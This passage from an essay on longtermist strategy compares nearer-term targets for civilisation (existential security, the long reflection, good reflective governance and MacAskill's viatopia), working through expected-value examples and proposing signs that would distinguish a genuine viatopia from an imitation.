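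Tarsney's model shows why finding such a basin matters. A difference has practically no chance of lasting a million years if events that cancel it happen once every thousand years on average, but a 37% chance if they happen once every million years. A nearer target therefore has to lie in a basin, or lead into one before the foresight horizon.

### What reaching a target is worth

People need to be able to tell in time whether they have reached the target. Its effects must last, and they should be good on many moral views. Call the target state I. The value of an effort to reach it is:

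(change in the chance of reaching I) × (expected value with I − expected value without I)

On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, if the future is worth 0.6 with the nearer target reached and 0.15 without it, raising the chance of reaching the target from 20% to 25% adds 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.15), or 0.0225, in expected value. Turning a 2.25% chance of extinction into a 2.25% chance of a best feasible future would add the same amount.

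This assumes that the effort changes only the chance of reaching I. Suppose the government raises that chance by taking emergency powers, which lower the value of the futures where it fails from 0.15 to 0.12. It still has a 75% chance of failing, so the powers reduce the expected value by 0.75 × 0.03, or 0.0225, which cancels the whole gain.

The target I must also cause the difference of 0.45. Wise societies may be more likely to reach I and might have done well without it. If wisdom accounts for 0.30 of the 0.45, pushing a less wise society into I adds only 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075.

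A target can also look good on one moral view and bad on another. Suppose reaching I replaces policy A's forecast with policy C's. This adds 0.195 on the original scores and about 0.04 on the fussy ones, but subtracts about 0.075 on the easygoing ones because C is more dangerous. A target that moved five percentage points of A's probability from empty to mostly great would help on all three sets of scores, but it would add only 0.0005 on the fussy ones, so people with that view could support it without making it a priority.

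### Existential security

The most modest candidate is existential security, which means keeping existential risk very low permanently. The risk has to be lower than most people would guess. At one in a thousand per century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 0.005%, while at one in a million per century it is 99%.

People can observe some of what this requires, such as the number of nuclear weapons or the quality of defences against engineered pathogens. A century without an existential catastrophe is much weaker evidence, because even if Ord's estimate of a 16% risk this century is right, there is an 84% chance that none will happen.

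Existential security has broad appeal as a target because survival is better than catastrophe on most moral views. But a civilisation could be safe for a billion years and still achieve only a tenth of what it could have. Existential security would then protect the mediocre future that is the main weakness of policy A.

### The long reflection

In the *long reflection*, civilisation would use such safety to work out what to do next. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a definition from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. Under this definition, civilisation would spend a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, working out what is ultimately of value before taking any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars.

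The obvious difficulty is stopping everything else from changing in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, points out that many small local choices are correlated and add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such drift for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear wars or pandemics. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also doubts that people could sustain the reflection for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment. He suggests that moral philosophy may need to be done within ordinary life rather than in isolation from it.

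According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection*, critics argue that eliminating nearly all existential risk would itself require irreversible decisions about space, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which people were supposed to postpone. *An ecosystem of organizations to initiate a “Hasty Reflection”* describes a similar tension between waiting for safety before reflecting and finishing the reflection before making risky choices. Economic and political pressures will probably force decisions before the world is safe or the reflection is finished, which is a reason to start reflecting early.

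Defenders of the long reflection can drop the requirement of a long halt to progress. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody could halt progress for 1,000 years, and notes that Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal. It argues that people should reflect before private actors transform the cosmos by accident, and predicts that AI will make this reflection much quicker by doing enormous amounts of intellectual work.

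Stefan Torges disputes how much AI can speed up reflection. In *How long is the long reflection?*, published in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, he distinguishes learning facts from becoming someone with different values. People can delegate only the learning. If an AI system tells someone that after enough reflection she would value a certain crystalline structure above everything else, she still won't value it, because only going through the reflection would change her. Predicting her choice doesn't help either. If the prediction stays true after she hears it, either she would have made that choice anyway or hearing the prediction led her to make it.

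She could let an AI system decide for her, but she would first have to choose between one that serves her present values and one that serves the values she might come to have. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, an earlier Forethought post that Torges quotes, says deliberation might take thousands of years or only months, depending on whether people defer to AI advisers. Torges thinks that "months" would mean handing the future to successors whose values seem alien to us. That is a real drawback of deliberating quickly. Slow deliberation could produce equally alien successors, but the people living through it could object at each step.

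### Good reflective governance

*Good reflective governance* means that the future is governed by a process that is good enough, and starts from a good enough point, to keep correcting itself until it reaches something great. The process could continue forever and take up new questions as they arise, so reflection doesn't have to be a separate phase of history.

The case for this target rests on how many things have to go right. If a great future needs twenty independent decisions and a society has a 50% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all twenty right is about one in a million. If it has a 99% chance on each, that rises to about 82%. Nearly all great futures would then come from societies that make decisions reliably, rather than from lucky ones. This argument is weaker if a few mistakes do little harm, as they would on an easygoing view.

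Good reflective governance could also be a basin of attraction, because a society that decides well will try to avoid traps and leave its successors at least as well equipped to decide. Existential security and good governance are compatible targets, since a society has to stay out of the catastrophe basin long enough to reach good governance.

Nobody knows everything such a process needs, so designing one within the planning horizon would be premature. People can work on conditions that seem to help, such as truth-seeking, sincerity and cooperation, and hope to reach the basin before the foresight horizon. Leaving out something essential is probably worse than including something unnecessary, because a good process can discard what it doesn't need. But some ingredients could distort the process from inside.

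### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate stage at which society is "on track" for a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to before deciding where to go. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter edition of his January 2026 essay, adds the more exact definition that a viatopia's expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

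On the scale used here, that means at least 0.5. Policy C, at 0.40, falls short, but would reach 0.5 if ten percentage points of its probability moved from empty to near-best. Whether a policy leads to viatopia depends heavily on the moral view used to score it. All three policies already do on the easygoing scores, while none comes close on the fussy scores. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill accepts that if excellent futures are easy to reach, viatopia isn't a very interesting idea, because society will probably get there anyway.

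The exact definition doesn't quite match the informal one. A society certain to reach a mostly great future worth 0.6 would count as a viatopia even with no chance of a near-best future. So would a society with a 75% chance of the best feasible future and a 25% chance of a hellish one worth −1. For people who reject numerical values, MacAskill offers another version that requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version excludes both societies and seems closer to what most people would want from a society "on track".

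To describe viatopia more concretely, MacAskill borrows from Rawls, who used *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The *societal primary goods* would help a society whatever future it aimed for:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
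- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society with terrible aims could use most of these too. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that help a society steer:

- a wide variety of futures stays possible
- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values
- better arguments tend to win over time
- decisions help people achieve what they value as fully as possible
- nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

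He calls the list provisional. It is compatible with both a long reflection and Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities try different ways of life, people can leave any they dislike, and no community can impose its vision on another.

The conditions can conflict. If many groups could each build a catastrophic weapon, concentrating power in one government might reduce the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says this view isn't crazy, but he favours spreading power widely because a single ruler would probably have the wrong values even after reflection, and would reflect less with nobody to argue with them as an equal. A policy can therefore do better on the list of primary goods while making it harder to steer towards a good outcome, and someone has to weigh the gain against the loss using the formula for a target's worth.

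| Target | What people could check | What has to last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential security | Known dangers and defences | The low risk | A safe society may achieve little |
| Long reflection | Whether irreversible decisions wait | The delay | It may need intrusive control |
| Good reflective governance | Whether institutions correct mistakes | The ability to correct them | Nobody knows all the ingredients |
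| Viatopia | Societal primary goods and steering conditions | The steering, until society finds a good course | Its definition refers to distant outcomes |

### Blueprints and piecemeal repairs

Philosophers since Plato have described supposedly ideal societies that look terrible to later readers, and Forethought sees no reason to expect later readers to judge our own designs more favorably. This is an argument against the utopian approach, which is to skip the intermediate stage, work out what an ideal society looks like and build it.

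Karl Popper proposed "piecemeal engineering", which the futurist Kevin Kelly later called "protopianism". People solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without a grand vision. The method resembles a hill-climbing algorithm, which can get stuck on a low hill because it always takes a small step upwards. MacAskill objects that piecemeal engineering gives no way to choose between urgent problems. For example, faster AI development might cure diseases sooner but leave less time to prevent a disaster.

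His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an AI that kills everyone would also be a near-term problem. This seems right, and a piecemeal reformer could compare the expected deaths on each side. But she would be more likely to miss a loss that nobody alive would notice, such as a settlement of space that permanently gave most galaxies to a few people.

Popper's followers have a stronger argument about knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a criticism of MacAskill's work in population ethics, argues that people discover which lives are worth living by trying them and arguing about them. A theorist who ranks whole futures in advance has to guess what those people will learn. Although the criticism isn't aimed at viatopia, it applies to the exact definition, which depends on someone's estimate of expected value. The steering conditions partly answer it by letting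 people make these discoveries themselves.

Charbel Raphael proposes combining the approaches. Small communities would try out positive visions, a separate budget would pay for solving the most pressing problems, and viatopia would serve as a shared aim. He thinks the shared aim is the hardest part because shared values usually come from history rather than design, though he cites the United Nations Charter as a partial precedent.

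### Whether viatopia is circular

Wiblin also asked whether viatopia is vacuous, since it amounts to reaching a position from which we are likely to reach a good future. MacAskill replied that it is deliberately a framework but still has practical consequences. It counts against handing the world over to an AI system built to pursue classical utilitarianism or any other favourite theory. It can also justify accepting slower progress against disease to avoid locking in a bad future.

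The sharper form of Wiblin's worry is that the definition is circular. The officials wanted a nearer target because they couldn't estimate the value of distant futures, but they would have to make that same estimate to identify a society with an expected value of at least 0.5.

Treating the list of conditions as a hypothesis avoids the circularity. Success then means a high expected value, and the hypothesis is that abundance, low risk, open debate and the other conditions produce it. Doctors similarly use blood pressure to predict health, but they have records of what happened to patients, and nobody has comparable data on the long-run outcomes of civilisations. Researchers can therefore test only the early steps, such as whether people who deliberate with better information correct more of their mistakes.

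Being easy to check also isn't enough to make a condition a good target. Economists can specify conditions under which competitive markets reach an efficient outcome, where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. A world with one immensely rich person and billions of miserable ones can be efficient in this sense. A market economy might still belong in a viatopia, but this result doesn't show that markets lead to a good future unless there is also some rule about who owns what.

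### Whether open options help

*Option value* is the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more. Suppose a society can lock in a future worth 0.4 now, or wait until it learns whether an alternative is worth 0.9 or −0.5, which are equally likely. If it waits and then chooses the better future, its expected value is 0.65. If it waits and then adopts the alternative whatever it has learned, its expected value is 0.2. Waiting is better only if the chance that it will choose well is above about 44%.

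Keeping options open also preserves bad ones, and the value of having the options depends on who will choose among them. For this reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave little weight to the option of not settling space.

The best reply is to close off some options on purpose. MacAskill asks only for "a wide variety" of futures. A permanent ban on torturing digital minds would remove some terrible futures and few that anyone wants. In the example, a rule that reliably blocked the alternative whenever it was worth −0.5 would make waiting worth 0.65 even for a careless society. Such a rule is safest when many moral views agree on what it forbids, and they would not agree on a ban on all space settlement.

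### Whether stability becomes lock-in

A viatopia that anyone could overthrow wouldn't last long enough to be useful, but whatever protects it could also protect its errors. MacAskill answers with the example of the US Constitutional Convention, where, as he recalls, about 40 people debated for three months. They mainly agreed on procedures, so they locked in a way of making later changes, which is very different from giving one family permanent power.

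Procedures can also protect injustice. The same constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people, who had no say in the matter. An amendment rule is therefore weak protection for anyone the founders excluded.

A viatopia needs more stability the longer society has to stay there. If good institutions have a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, they have about a 90% chance of lasting a century but almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. A long stay would require much stronger enforcement, which also makes errors permanent. Forethought leaves the length open because AI might make reflection quick. If Torges is right that people can't delegate changes in their own values, using AI to shorten the stay is a less promising way to limit this danger.

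### Whether reflection can go permanently wrong

A thoughtful dictatorship could reflect for centuries and miss almost everything of value. It would protect its way of thinking as carefully as a good society would, and each would believe it had improved. This stability is therefore an advantage only if it keeps a society heading toward a good outcome.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill lists several ways reflection could fail. People may have no interest in it, reflect badly, or reason well from bad starting intuitions. They may accept an argument and then do nothing, which he thinks is the most likely failure. Some may refuse to consider a rival view for fear of losing their faith, and future technology could let them make that refusal permanent.

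The natural precaution is to avoid committing everyone to one process. If several communities reflect separately and can compare results, a mistake in one is less likely to ruin the future, and compromise between them doesn't require full agreement. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests protections against concentrated power, such as buying military AI from several providers and limiting even senior executives' access to powerful systems. These measures don't help if every community shares the same blind spot. They also make global coordination harder, so they may raise the risk of catastrophe.

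### Signs of a real viatopia

A society might claim to be a viatopia because it is rich, peaceful and holds public debates. To distinguish a genuine viatopia from an imitation, people need tests that an imitation would probably fail. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that the society is genuine, and that a genuine one would pass a given test 90% of the time. If an imitation would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the observer's estimate only to 27%. If an imitation would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the estimate to 69%.

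| Question | Evidence that is easy to fake | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is catastrophic risk low? | No disaster has happened recently | Outsiders test the defences and publish the failures |
| Do better arguments win? | Officials hold consultations | Leaders have reversed important policies at a cost to themselves |
| Are other futures still possible? | The law permits change | Large commitments expire unless people renew them, and some have expired |
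| Is power widely shared? | There are elections | Rulers have lost and left office, and no single person controls the armed forces or the most capable AI systems |
| Can people live differently? | Minorities have formal rights | Dissenting communities have money and land, and people move between them |
| Does anyone protect those without a vote? | Leaders express concern | Animals or digital minds have gained protections that voters had to pay for |

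The observer should look for these signs over several changes of government, because one good leader could produce most of them for a while. Unanimous agreement about values might mean that everyone has followed the same good arguments, or that dissenters have learned to keep quiet. The observer could find out more by asking what happened to the last people who disagreed.
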